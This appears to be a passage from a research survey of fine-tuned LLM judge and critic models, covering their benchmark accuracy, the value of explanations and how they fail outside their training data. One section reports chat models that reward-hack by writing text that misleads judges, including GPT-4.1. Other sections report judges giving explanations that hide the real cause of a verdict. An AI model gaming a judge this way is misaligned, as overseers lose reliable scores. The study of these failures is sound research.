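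Both the prompts and the labels changed between the two tests, so the fall from 0.732 to 0.314 doesn't measure how much worse the critic does on unfamiliar tasks. Human scores may also be less consistent than GPT-4o's. Correlating the critic's scores with GPT-4o's on the second set would help separate these causes. Comparing models within one test is safer. On the human scores, training closed a little over half of the gap between the 7-billion-parameter base model and GPT-4o, and about 70% of the gap for the larger model.

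The choice of base model also explains much of LLaVA-Critic's lead over Prometheus-Vision. When Xiong and colleagues trained Prometheus-Vision's base model, LLaVA-1.5, on their own data, its scores had a correlation of 0.228 with people's scores, compared with 0.213 for Prometheus-Vision. The newer LLaVA-OneVision reached 0.314 with the same data, although the two base models had been about equally poor at scoring before training.

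The researchers tested the critics' comparisons on 2,000 pairs of answers from WildVision Arena, where people vote on models' answers about images. With ties excluded, the smaller critic agreed with people on 72.2% of pairs and the larger one on 73.6%, up from 64.0% and 70.8% before training. GPT-4o reached 73.4%. The larger critic's lead over GPT-4o is four pairs at most, so the two are effectively equal. On the unfamiliar prompts of MLLM-as-a-Judge, the critics reached 68.9% and 71.5%, a little below GPT-4o's 73.6%.

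Results on MLLM-as-a-Judge depend heavily on the evaluation code. The benchmark's creators had not released all of theirs, so Xiong and colleagues rebuilt it. On pairs of answers about charts, GPT-4V's accuracy without ties was 84.9% in the original paper but only 49.5% in the rebuilt version. Xiong and colleagues' scores for different judges can be compared with one another, but not with the original scores. Because the image adds so little accuracy on this benchmark, a good result is weak evidence that a critic checks answers against the picture.

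The two formats helped each other. Training on scores alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's pairwise accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge from 55.0% to 66.4%, and training on comparisons alone raised it to 65.9%. Training on both raised it to 68.9%, and the model's scores agreed with people at least as well as after training on scores alone. The combined set is also larger, which may account for some of the gain, but there is no sign that learning one format made the critic worse at the other.

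Results from an outside test were less favorable. *VL-RewardBench* reports that LLaVA-Critic chose the better answer in 52.9% of cases when it scored the two answers separately and 47.4% when it compared them directly. Both results are well above the base model's 38.2%, but guessing would give about 50%. Separate scoring worked better for catching hallucinations (claims about things that are not in the image), while direct comparison reached 60.0% on reasoning tasks.

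### Using the critic to train other models

LLaVA-Critic can also choose training data for a chat model. Xiong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each question about an image, and the critic compared every pair in both orders, which makes 20 comparisons. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be the score of answer *j* relative to answer *i*. The total reward for answer *i* is

*r*ᵢ = Σ_{k≠i} *a*ₖᵢ − Σ_{l≠i} *a*ᵢₗ.

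The first sum measures how well answer *i* does against the others, and the second measures how well the others do against it. The answers with the highest and lowest totals become the better and worse outputs for DPO.

The minus sign is essential. Suppose each answer has a quality *s*, and the critic's relative score is the difference in quality plus a fixed bonus *b* for the answer shown second, so *a*ᵢⱼ = *s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ + *b*. Subtracting the second sum cancels the bonus and leaves twice the sum of the differences between *s*ᵢ and the other answers' qualities. For three answers with qualities 3, 5 and 8, the rewards are −14, −2 and 16, whatever the bonus. Adding the two sums would instead cancel the qualities and give every answer the same reward.

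After each round of DPO, the improved model wrote new answers and the process was repeated. The table shows the results after three rounds for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision, with three different judges choosing the training pairs.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | Base model as judge | LLaVA-Critic as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 90.7 | 98.6 | 100.3 | 100.6 |
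| LLaVA-Wilder | 67.8 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| WildVision-Bench | 54.0 | 66.6 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| LiveBench | 77.1 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 86.4 |
| MMHal-Bench | 3.19 | 3.79 | 3.91 | 3.79 |

LLaVA-Critic and the base model, which had no training as a judge, were both about as useful as GPT-4o. On every benchmark in the table, the base model's verdicts produced more than 80% of the improvement that LLaVA-Critic's did. This is surprising because the base model scored answers badly in the earlier tests. Combining 20 comparisons probably averages out many errors, and DPO uses only the best and worst of the five answers, which are the easiest to tell apart.

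The benchmarks may also make the critic look better than it is, because GPT models grade most of them and LLaVA-Critic learned to imitate GPT-4o using prompts from four of the five. The improvement didn't carry over to tests of general ability. MMBench and MMStar scores hardly changed, and the score on MM-Vet, which tests combined visual skills, fell from 57.5 to 54.4. As with PandaLM's hyperparameter search, the critic mainly helped improve the style and quality of open-ended answers.

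The critic can also pick answers when the model is in use. Having the critic choose the best of five answers from the improved model raised the model's LLaVA-Wilder score from 71.6 to 74.8, nearly as large a gain as three rounds of DPO had produced.

### LLaVA-Critic-R1

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, kept LLaVA-Critic's 40,000 comparisons but discarded the reasons that GPT-4o had written for them. They argued that training on those reasons could turn a critic into a copy of GPT's judgments. Their critic instead writes its own reasoning and then a verdict, and learns through reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward is

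*r* = 0.9 × *r*_verdict + 0.1 × *r*_format,

where each part is either 0 or 1. The format part requires the reasoning and the final verdict to appear in marked places. A wrong verdict in the right format earns 0.1, and a right one earns 1.

This training raised Qwen-2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 50.7% to 61.5% on VL-RewardBench and from 71.8% to 74.7% on MM-RLHF, a second judging benchmark. Supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs with GPT-4o's reasons reached only 51.9% and 72.1%. Because the pairs were the same, most of the gain over the base model came from the training method.

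Much of the benefit came from reasoning before deciding. When Wang, Li and colleagues rewarded only the format, accuracy on VL-RewardBench still rose to 55.6%, achieving almost half of the full gain. But accuracy on MM-RLHF fell to 69.6%.

Although it had trained only on judging, the critic also became better at answering questions. Its score on MathVision, a set of math problems with pictures, rose from 22.1% to 30.6%. When it wrote 128 answers to each problem and chose one through a knockout of paired comparisons, it scored 44.1%, compared with 32.9% for taking the most common answer. At least one of the 128 answers was correct for 97.7% of the problems. Some of those were surely lucky guesses, but the critic still missed many correct answers.

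Training the model to answer questions, by contrast, made it a worse judge. ThinkLite-VL, which was trained from the same base model using reinforcement learning on 70,000 ordinary visual questions, averaged 57.2% on the two judging benchmarks, compared with 61.3% for the base model. Training LLaVA-Critic-R1 on the same questions after its critic training lowered its average from 68.1% to 62.9%. Losing an ability through later training on another task is called catastrophic forgetting.

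The order of training affected how much performance the model lost. A model that learned to answer first and judge second did better at both tasks than one trained in the opposite order, averaging 64.9% on judging. The two models had the same size and training data, so a lack of capacity can't be the only reason the other model did worse.

### M-Judger

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, focused on judges' tendency to favor long, convincing arguments. Their benchmark, M-JudgeBench, has 3,712 pairs. In one group, the correct answer is a single line such as "Final Answer: X" and the wrong one is a detailed argument. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model without special training as a judge, chose the correct line in 2.7% of these pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 23.3%. The questions were hard,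 since none of the models that wrote the arguments had solved them. But a judge that guessed would get half right, so such low scores show a strong preference for the longer text.

To train against this preference, Chen and colleagues generated solutions with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a solution step by step, tries different continuations and spends more attempts on the promising ones. They paired both short and long correct solutions from the search with incorrect ones of both lengths, so the better answer couldn't be identified by length alone.

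They made about 13,000 of these pairs and collected another 142,000 from public datasets. They trained the best version of their judge, M-Judger, first with supervised fine-tuning on the public pairs and then with reinforcement learning on a mixture of both kinds. M-Judger gives only a verdict, such as "Answer 1 is better", so it is not a critic model that explains its decisions.

Fine-tuning on public data alone strengthened the 4-billion-parameter model's preference for shorter solutions. Before training, the model was right on 76.9% of pairs with a short correct solution and a long wrong one, and on 40.3% of pairs with a long correct solution and a short wrong one. After fine-tuning on the public pairs, these figures were 97.9% and 6.5%, because the model chose the shorter solution almost every time. Reinforcement learning with the balanced pairs brought them to 80.3% and 41.9%, both slightly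 better than before training.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, overall accuracy on M-JudgeBench rose from 50.8% to 53.5% with the public data and to 62.4% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 63.9% to 80.8%, but on Multimodal RewardBench it stayed between 65% and 66%. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) introduced that benchmark, which has 5,211 expert-labelled pairs in areas such as knowledge, reasoning and safety. The best models tested in that paper in early 2025 reached 72%, but Chen and colleagues left out the safety pairs, so the figures are not directly comparable.

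LLaVA-Critic and its two successors all have results on VL-RewardBench, so readers can compare the effect of judge training with that of newer base models.

| Judge | Base model | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic, separate scores | LLaVA-OneVision | 38.2% | 52.9% | 14.7 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 50.7% | 61.5% | 10.8 |
| M-Judger | Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9% | 80.8% | 16.8 |

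Different teams ran these tests with different prompts, so small differences mean little. M-Judger's lead over LLaVA-Critic is much larger, at about 28 points, but their base models were already about 26 points apart. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had no training as a judge, did better than the trained LLaVA-Critic and LLaVA-Critic-R1.

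## Whether explanations improve verdicts and show their real grounds

M-Judger judges well without explaining its verdicts, but explanations may still be useful. Learning to write them may make a critic's verdicts more accurate, and so may writing the explanation before the verdict. The explanation may also show the user what decided the verdict. Each of these benefits needs separate evidence, because a critic could learn a lot from explanations in training and still give misleading ones in use.

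When LLaVA-Critic chooses answer B and then writes that the toy train has four cars, the remark can't have caused the choice, but it could still accurately describe the reason for it. The output would look the same whether the model registered the number of cars while processing the picture and chose B because of it, or chose B for some other reason, such as its wording, and added a plausible argument afterwards.

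Training a model to give reasons can improve its verdicts even when it writes the reasons after the verdict, because the same parameters produce both. For example, to make the words "four cars" more probable in an explanation, training has to strengthen whatever in the model detects the number of cars, and the model can then use that to reach its verdict too.

### Training on explanations

Wang and colleagues used PandaLM-7B to test whether explanations improve verdicts. Trained on verdicts alone, the model agreed with the human label on 47.25% of the 999 test pairs. Agreement rose to 59.26% when the training data also contained reasons and reference answers. They conclude that both additions help the model understand the task. But they added the two together, so the experiment doesn't establish which one helped. The gain could have come from the reference answers, which give the model practice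 in solving the task rather than in criticizing other people's solutions.

The verdict-only PandaLM's low score is exactly what a judge would get by always replying "Response 2" (472 of 999). Such a judge would have an F1 of about 0.30, and the verdict-only PandaLM had 0.32. It seems to have given the same reply almost every time, and so to have learned almost nothing about judging.

The two scores may come from different procedures. Wang and colleagues usually record a tie when swapping the answers' order changes the verdict. Under that rule, a judge that always chose the second position would get only ties and score 10.5%. They probably tested the verdict-only version with the answers in one order.

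Huang and colleagues found that verdicts alone can be enough. They trained three new judges on each early text critic's data. The first was Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, which writes its verdict as text. The second was the same model with a new output layer that classifies instead of writing text. The third was a classifier based on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model about one twentieth the size.

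| Judge | PandaLM's test | JudgeLM's test | Auto-J's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writes | 72.4% | 82.4% | 47.6% |
| Vicuna, classifies | 70.9% | 82.2% | 46.8% |
| DeBERTa, classifies | 72.3% | 81.3% | 31.7% |

DeBERTa probably did poorly on Auto-J's test because many of the examples exceed its limit of 512 tokens. Its F1 on PandaLM's test was also lower than the writing judge's (51.8 against 60.8), so it may have done badly on ties, which are rare and hardly affect accuracy. Otherwise, the judges that only classify did about as well as the one that writes. The three judges also made similar decisions on JudgeLM's test, where the verdicts of any two matched with an F1 of 83 to 85, compared with about 65 between each judge and GPT-4.

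These accuracies can't be compared directly with PandaLM's 59.3%. The released PandaLM scored 69.0% when Huang and colleagues tested it, probably because they treated order and ties differently. But the Vicuna classifier slightly outscored the released PandaLM in the same test. The verdicts alone in PandaLM's data are therefore enough to train a judge about as good as PandaLM, and the version that scored 47.25% more likely did so because its training run failed than because it lacked reasons. Huang and colleagues varied whether the judge writes, which is not quite the same as varying whether it learns from explanations.

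*Think-J* includes a more direct comparison. It fine-tuned two models on correct verdicts, with and without reasoning before them, using two sets of human preferences, HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF. It then tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs about chat, safety and reasoning.

| Model and training data | Verdicts only | Reasoning and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 54.6% | 74.8% |
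| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 83.5% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The results are one large gain, one small gain, one loss and one tie. The large gain resembles PandaLM's. Llama-3-8B scored 68.8% before any training, so training on verdicts alone had made it much worse, lowering its score almost to the level of guessing. Including reasons may make this kind of training less likely to fail, but there is little sign that they help much when verdict-only training works.

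### Reasoning before the verdict

The reasoning in *Think-J*'s comparison came before the verdict, so it could also have helped at the moment of judging. Huang and colleagues tested this separately by asking existing judges to explain first and then decide. GPT-3.5's accuracy on PandaLM's test rose from 64.4% to 70.0%, and GPT-4's from 75.8% to 77.1%. JudgeLM and PandaLM still gave the verdict first, as they had in training, and their accuracy fell by less than one point. This shows that fine-tuning had made them worse at following instructions about how to judge, but leaves open whether reasoning would have helped them.

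Asking a judge for its reasons before its verdict can also make it less accurate. In *Think-J*'s tests, doing so lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 68.8% to 58.8%, with the largest fall on safety questions, and made no difference to Qwen2.5-7B. The order also made little difference for JudgeLM. Giving reasons first helps only if they lead to a better verdict than the model would have reached without them, and a weak model's reasons may not.

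Reinforcement learning is meant to improve a judge's reasoning. *Think-J* illustrates this aim with a request to sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 from largest to smallest. One answer is correct, and the other wrongly puts 9.11 first but is written as a full sentence. In the example, an ordinary judge prefers the wrong answer for its formatting, while a judge trained to think before deciding notes that 9.9 is larger than 9.11 and chooses the correct answer.

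Think-J's developers trained it in two steps. They started with 10,000 answer pairs and kept those that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts. Removing similar questions and doubtful labels left 707 pairs, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its thinking for each. Fine-tuning on this set raised Llama-3-8B from 68.8% to 76.5% on RewardBench and Qwen2.5-7B from 77.4% to 80.0%. The developers then trained both models on HelpSteer2 using GRPO, the method behind LLaVA-Critic-R1, with a reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for a wrong format. This raised their RewardBench scores to 84.1% and 85.3%, respectively.

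A classifier trained on the same preferences without written reasoning reached 83.9% with Llama and 77.3% with Qwen, so reasoning made almost no difference for one model but a large difference for the other. With HH-RLHF as the training data, Think-J led the classifier by 1.4 and 3 points. Training on the least reliable parts of HH-RLHF pushed the classifier below chance, while Think-J held fairly steady.

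Reasoning written by another model was less useful. The developers also tried classifiers that read a critique before scoring, in one case a critique by DeepSeek-R1. In eight comparisons with the plain classifier, the critique helped in two, made no difference in one and did harm in five. So a judge has to learn to use reasons as well as have them available before its verdict.

Whitehouse and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train their judge, J1, to think before deciding. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists J1's 8-billion-parameter version at 85.7% on RewardBench and 73.4% on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether style can mislead a judge. Llama-3.1-70B, an ordinary chat model almost nine times as large, scored 84.0% and 65.5%. J1's bigger lead on RM-Bench fits the idea that reasoning helps a judge look past style, but its training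 differs from the chat model's in other ways.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) is the most careful comparison of judges with and without reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the judgments of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model they used as the standard. Some of the smaller models learned to output only the verdict, while others first learned to copy the large model's reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning.

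In pairwise comparison, the 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with the standard on 90.0% of pairs without reasoning and 94.8% with it. For scores, Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha rose from 0.80 when the judge wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning to 0.86 with 200 tokens and 0.89 with 980. A 14-billion-parameter judge reached 0.88 without reasoning, about the same as the smaller judge with long reasoning.

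This is good evidence that reasoning before giving a verdict can improve agreement. But agreement was measured against the verdicts of another model, gpt-oss-120b, and the reasoning judges had seen how that model reasons. They may have become better at predicting its verdicts, including its mistakes, without becoming better at judging.

The second half of the study suggests that this is what happened. Liu and colleagues used the judges to train chat models, rewarding them for high scores. With judges that didn't reason, the chat models eventually got almost perfect scores from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. This is reward hacking, and larger judges only delayed it. With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, which looked like a success.

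When the researchers read the answers, they found that the chat model with the best results had stopped answering the questions and had learned to write text that misleads judges. It fooled gpt-oss-120b even after the researchers rewrote the prompt to warn against the trick. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred its creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. When Liu and colleagues trained the judges without copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the chat models again fooled only the judge that trained them. The reasoning judges had apparently copied gpt-oss-120b so closely that they shared its weaknesses, which their high agreement scores did not reveal.

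### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A judge can also choose the right answer for bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wanted ads for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Experts preferred answer B. They pointed out that answer A never mentions the app's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but it praised B's emoji and the heading that described the ads as "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters. The larger o3 chose B too, and gave three of the experts' four points.

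To measure this on a larger scale, Wang, Liu and colleagues split experts' written reasons into separate points and asked 19 models for a verdict and their five main reasons. Another model then matched the two lists, using each reason at most once. Even the best models gave only about 40% of the experts' points. Models with similar accuracy often matched very different shares of these points, and o3-mini matched only about half as many as o3. A low match doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad, because experts leave out valid points too, but o3-mini's reasons in the example would be hard to defend.

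In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted how many correct verdicts came with an explanation that missed the decisive point. They used HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs with experts' comments.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Of these, missed the decisive point |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |

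RRM-32B and RM-R1 are open models trained specifically to reason before judging, so this training doesn't guarantee good reasons. The four judges are almost equal in accuracy (first column) but vary much more in the second column. Turning on a chat model's thinking mode usually helped. It lowered GPT-5's rate from 20.5% to 11.7%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 got worse, rising from 24.9% to 29.5%. Gemini 3 Pro had the best result, 5.6%, but this means little because it also prepared the reference explanations and graded all the models' answers.

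A judge's bad reasons may matter even to someone who uses only its verdicts. Lai and colleagues trained the same chat model twice, once with RRM-32B as the judge and once with Qwen3-14B. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse, although the two judges were equally accurate on three benchmarks. Two judges are too few to prove that the reasons caused the difference, but a judge that favors bullet points would plausibly train another model to write them.

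One cause of the mismatch is that a pairwise verdict has only two possible values, so a judge that guesses is right half the time. A guess is much less likely to be right on a mathematics problem, where the answer could be any number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models often reached the right verdict with a flawed critique, but very rarely reached the right answer to a mathematics problem by flawed reasoning.

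Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct verdicts can make a judge's reasons worse. Three studies from 2026 measured the quality of reasons before such training, after it, and after training that also rewarded good reasons.

| Measure | Before | Reward for verdicts only | Reward for reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' points that the judge also gave | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Correct verdicts that named the decisive point, 14B judge | 60.0% | 53.1% | 70.8% |
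| The same, 8B judge | 54.2% | 55.4% | 65.4% |
| Correct verdicts on single criteria | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |

The first row comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues, the next two from Lai and colleagues and the last from Chen, Zhao and colleagues. When training rewarded only the verdict, reasons got worse in three of the four cases and improved by just one point in the other. Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge seems to have found easier ways to pick the winner and then written reasons to fit its choice. When they rewarded reasons as well, one-sided praise almost disappeared.

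In work that appeared in November 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues tried to train each step of the evaluation. Their judge lists criteria that suit the question, decides which answer is better on each one, and then gives an overall verdict. During training, a second model decides which answer is better on each criterion separately, without seeing the overall verdict. The judge receives reward when its decision on a criterion matches the second model's, so if it awards every criterion to the answer it rated better overall, it loses reward wherever the second model disagrees. The training also steers the judge toward the criteria in a reference list, which it doesn't need after training.

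Overall accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 72.8% before reinforcement learning, 74.9% with a reward for verdicts only and 76.7% with the full method. With the verdict-only reward, the verdicts improved but the decisions on single criteria got worse. Judging the explanations by the accuracy of the verdicts would therefore have wrongly suggested that they had improved too.

Training judges to give better reasons improves their verdicts by widely varying amounts. Chen, Zhao and colleagues gained just under two points over verdict-only training, and Lai and colleagues gained less than one on the same dataset. Wang, Liu and colleagues gained nine points on JudgeBench with a 14-billion-parameter model. Some of the improvement in the reasons is probably imitation of a particular style. In one study, the match with people's reasons rose only from 23.9% to 25.3% on creative writing, which was outside the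 training data. In the other two, large models prepared many of the reference reasons used in training, so the judges partly learned to imitate those models' output.

### Whether the stated reasons decided the verdict

A judge may give all of the experts' reasons and still have decided on other grounds, so comparing its explanations with theirs can't show why it reached a verdict. A better test is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict or the explanation changes.

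*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges. In most of the tests, the judge compared two summaries that were paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. The researchers varied only the labels, which might attribute one summary to a language model and the other to an older program. When the judges saw false labels first and then the true ones, they changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases. If a judge changes its verdict because of a label but explains its choice by accuracy and fluency, the explanation leaves out the real cause.

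The explanations also changed a lot when the verdict stayed the same, but this is weaker evidence because a small prompt change can make a model reword the same reason. Tapwal and colleagues therefore checked whether the new wording leaned toward the label. It did in about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B, but in no more than 10% for three of the five judges.

They also tested a remedy in which the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and can't change them later. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone before giving a verdict. With this method, the judges changed their verdicts in only 5% to 22% of cases after the labels were corrected. Part of the improvement may come from ties, since a judge that has declared a tie has less reason to switch sides. The judges correctly called 82% to 94% of the equal pairs ties, which they had almost never done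 before. But ties are probably not the whole explanation. With a simpler prompt, the judges reasoned through the same criteria before deciding, but didn't first write notes they couldn't change. They called 71% to 84% of the equal pairs ties, yet still changed their verdicts in 76% to 82% of cases.

A judge can write its reasons first and still give a verdict that doesn't follow from them. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it learned to give verdicts that contradicted the reasons it had just written. Tapwal and colleagues describe resistance to misleading labels, which their own test measures, as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy explanation.

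A well-written explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right, and weaker evidence of how the judge model reached it. The same seems to hold outside the evaluation of AI answers. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of models that predicted human-rights rulings, found that the quality of the written reasoning was almost unrelated to whether the prediction matched the court's decision.

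An explanation is more useful when the user can check it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, wrong verdicts almost always came with wrong critiques, so if the reasons are correct and include the most important point, the verdict is probably right too. A flawed explanation is harder to interpret, because right verdicts often come with flawed explanations. The user can check the explanation in the toy-train example by counting the cars in the picture, but in an unfamiliar field such as medicine, the reasons may be as hard to check as the answers.

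Asking another model whether the reasons are correct may not help much. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this on explanations of why a system had denied a request. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct, but their ratings were little better than chance at identifying those that would help the person get the request allowed. When asked instead whether changing the facts named in the explanation would reverse the decision, two of the judges separated good explanations from bad ones very well, while the third still did poorly.

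Users of a critic can answer the same kind of question without another model. In the toy-train example, a user could correct the answer's mistake about the train's motion and have the critic score the answer again. If the score stays at 85, the mistake probably had little effect on the score.

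## Where fine-tuned critics fail outside their training data

In-domain tests are a poor guide to how well a critic will do on a user's own material. A user may want scores instead of comparisons, care about one criterion, work in law or medicine, or need to judge answers from a model released after the critic. Some of these changes hurt a critic's performance more than others.

### A different evaluation format

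Huang and colleagues ran four early text critics on one another's test sets, changing the prompts only as much as the format required. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained only on comparisons of answers, Prometheus only on scores for single answers, and Auto-J on both. In the table, the first three tests use comparisons and the last uses scores.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
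|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B, both answers at once | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| Prometheus-13B, each answer separately | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | – |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Fine-tuned critics did only a little worse when they moved from one comparison test to another. On PandaLM's own test, Auto-J beat PandaLM and JudgeLM came within a point of it, although both had trained on different instructions from PandaLM's and on answers from different models. Auto-J's test was hard for every judge, including GPT-4.

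Changing the format hurt performance much more. When Prometheus saw both answers at once, it agreed with people on 29.0% of PandaLM's pairs, far below the 47.2% that a judge would get by always choosing the second answer. Scoring each answer separately and picking the one with the higher score raised its accuracy on Auto-J's test from 16.2% to 47.8%, above both JudgeLM and PandaLM. So Prometheus could often identify the better answer but had trouble doing so when it had to compare the two directly. Even with separate scoring, it reached only 45.3% on PandaLM's test, perhaps because it has just five possible scores and so produces many ties, which people rarely chose.

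The critics trained on comparisons were also poor at scoring. Auto-J did better than the other two, although only 960 of its roughly 4,400 training examples were evaluations of single answers. A small amount of training in a second format may help a lot, but Auto-J is also larger than the others.

Multi-turn conversations are another change of format for the four critics, which were all trained on single questions and answers. On MT-Bench's multi-turn data, they agreed with the labels 49% to 55% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

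Huang and colleagues also added a few worked examples to the prompt, which often helps ordinary chat models. JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test fell from 68.2% to 41.1%, and PandaLM's didn't change. Huang and colleagues present these results as a weakness of fine-tuned critics, but GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9%. The examples were chosen at random and may have been unhelpful.

### Wrong answers that look good

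LLMBar, a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, contains pairs of answers in which only one follows the instruction. In four of its five sets, the wrong answer looks better. For example, if a user asked for a one-line summary, the wrong answer might be a fluent, detailed paragraph. The table gives each judge's accuracy on the ordinary set and its average accuracy across the four misleading sets.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs |
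|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 62.0% | 31.1% |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.0% | 26.7% |
| Auto-J-13B | 70.0% | 28.3% |
| Prometheus-7B | 53.0% | 25.0% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 62.0% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% |

PandaLM's worst result was 16.5%, on a set where GPT-4 reached 64.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so something about the wrong answers led the critics to choose them. Huang and colleagues suggest that a critic's good in-domain results may also depend on surface features that usually accompany quality in ordinary data.

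The paper suggests that a model trained to write fluent, wordy text may come to prefer such text as a judge. In support, the DeBERTa classifier, which doesn't write, did better than the critics. But this explanation is weak, because GPT-4 also learned by predicting text and did far better than DeBERTa, which was itself below chance on three of the four misleading sets.

Prompted general-purpose models can have this weakness too. On M-JudgeBench's hard questions, even Gemini 2.5 Pro usually preferred a long wrong argument to a correct one-line answer. Stronger models seem to rely on surface features such as length only when they can't work out which answer is correct.

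### A single criterion

A user may want a critic to judge only one quality, such as whether an answer is factually correct. Huang and colleagues tested this with HaluEval, a set of texts with and without invented facts. GPT-4 was right on 72.5% of answers to questions, 72.0% of summaries and 84.5% of dialogues. Auto-J was right on 58.3%, 53.1% and 63.1%, and Prometheus was close to chance on all three.

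They then replaced the criterion in the prompt with each critic's original general instructions. Accuracy rose slightly on all three kinds of text and on a test of toxic language, though it should have fallen if the critics had been following the criterion. This is surprising for Prometheus, whose training data contained 1,000 different rubrics, but less so for Auto-J, whose developers deliberately kept criteria out of its training prompts.

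One of Huang and colleagues' own results goes against their conclusion that both critics had lost the general ability to follow instructions. On pairs of answers from the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench, Auto-J was right 71.8% of the time with its general prompt and 86.9% of the time when the prompt asked about safety. Auto-J could still respond to a criterion in the prompt, at least when comparing answers, the format that made up most of its training.

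### Law and biology

PandaLM was trained on general instructions, so Wang and colleagues also tested it on specialized questions. They had two open chat models, Vicuna and Alpaca, answer questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, and from two biomedical sets, PubMedQA and BioASQ. They treated GPT-4's verdicts on the answers as correct because they didn't have time to collect human ones.

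| Test | PandaLM-7B | PandaLM-70B |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM's own test, human labels | 59.3% | 66.9% |
| Law (LSAT) | 47.2% | 66.0% |
| Biomedicine (PubMedQA) | 61.5% | 76.9% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 51.5% | 77.3% |

The larger critic did about as well on law as on its own test and better on biology. The smaller one lost 12 points on law and 8 on BioASQ. These results seem to show that a large enough critic can handle an unfamiliar subject without extra training.

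But the evidence is thin. Wang and colleagues compare these results with the 33% expected from random guessing among a win, a loss and a tie. GPT-4 tended to prefer Vicuna, though, so a judge that always chose Vicuna could have scored well above 33%. The samples may also have been small. The biomedical sets supposedly had 1,000 questions each, but accuracies such as 61.54% and 51.52% are impossible with exactly 1,000 pairs. The law results would fit 25 and 35 correct verdicts out of 53.

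The labels are also a problem, because PandaLM can agree with GPT-4 on a legal question and still be wrong if GPT-4 misunderstood the law. People checked only 30 of the BioASQ samples, and they looked at whether the judges favored the same chat model overall. A hospital or law firm would need labels from its own experts before it could rely on such a critic.

### Answers from newer models

A critic may also have to judge answers from models that didn't exist when its developers collected the training data. Wang and colleagues had PandaLM compare answers from tuned versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, in 100 pairs for each of three model sizes. Like the human annotators, PandaLM preferred Llama 2 overall at each size. It agreed with the annotators on 71 pairs for the smallest models, 68 for the middle size and 66 for the largest.

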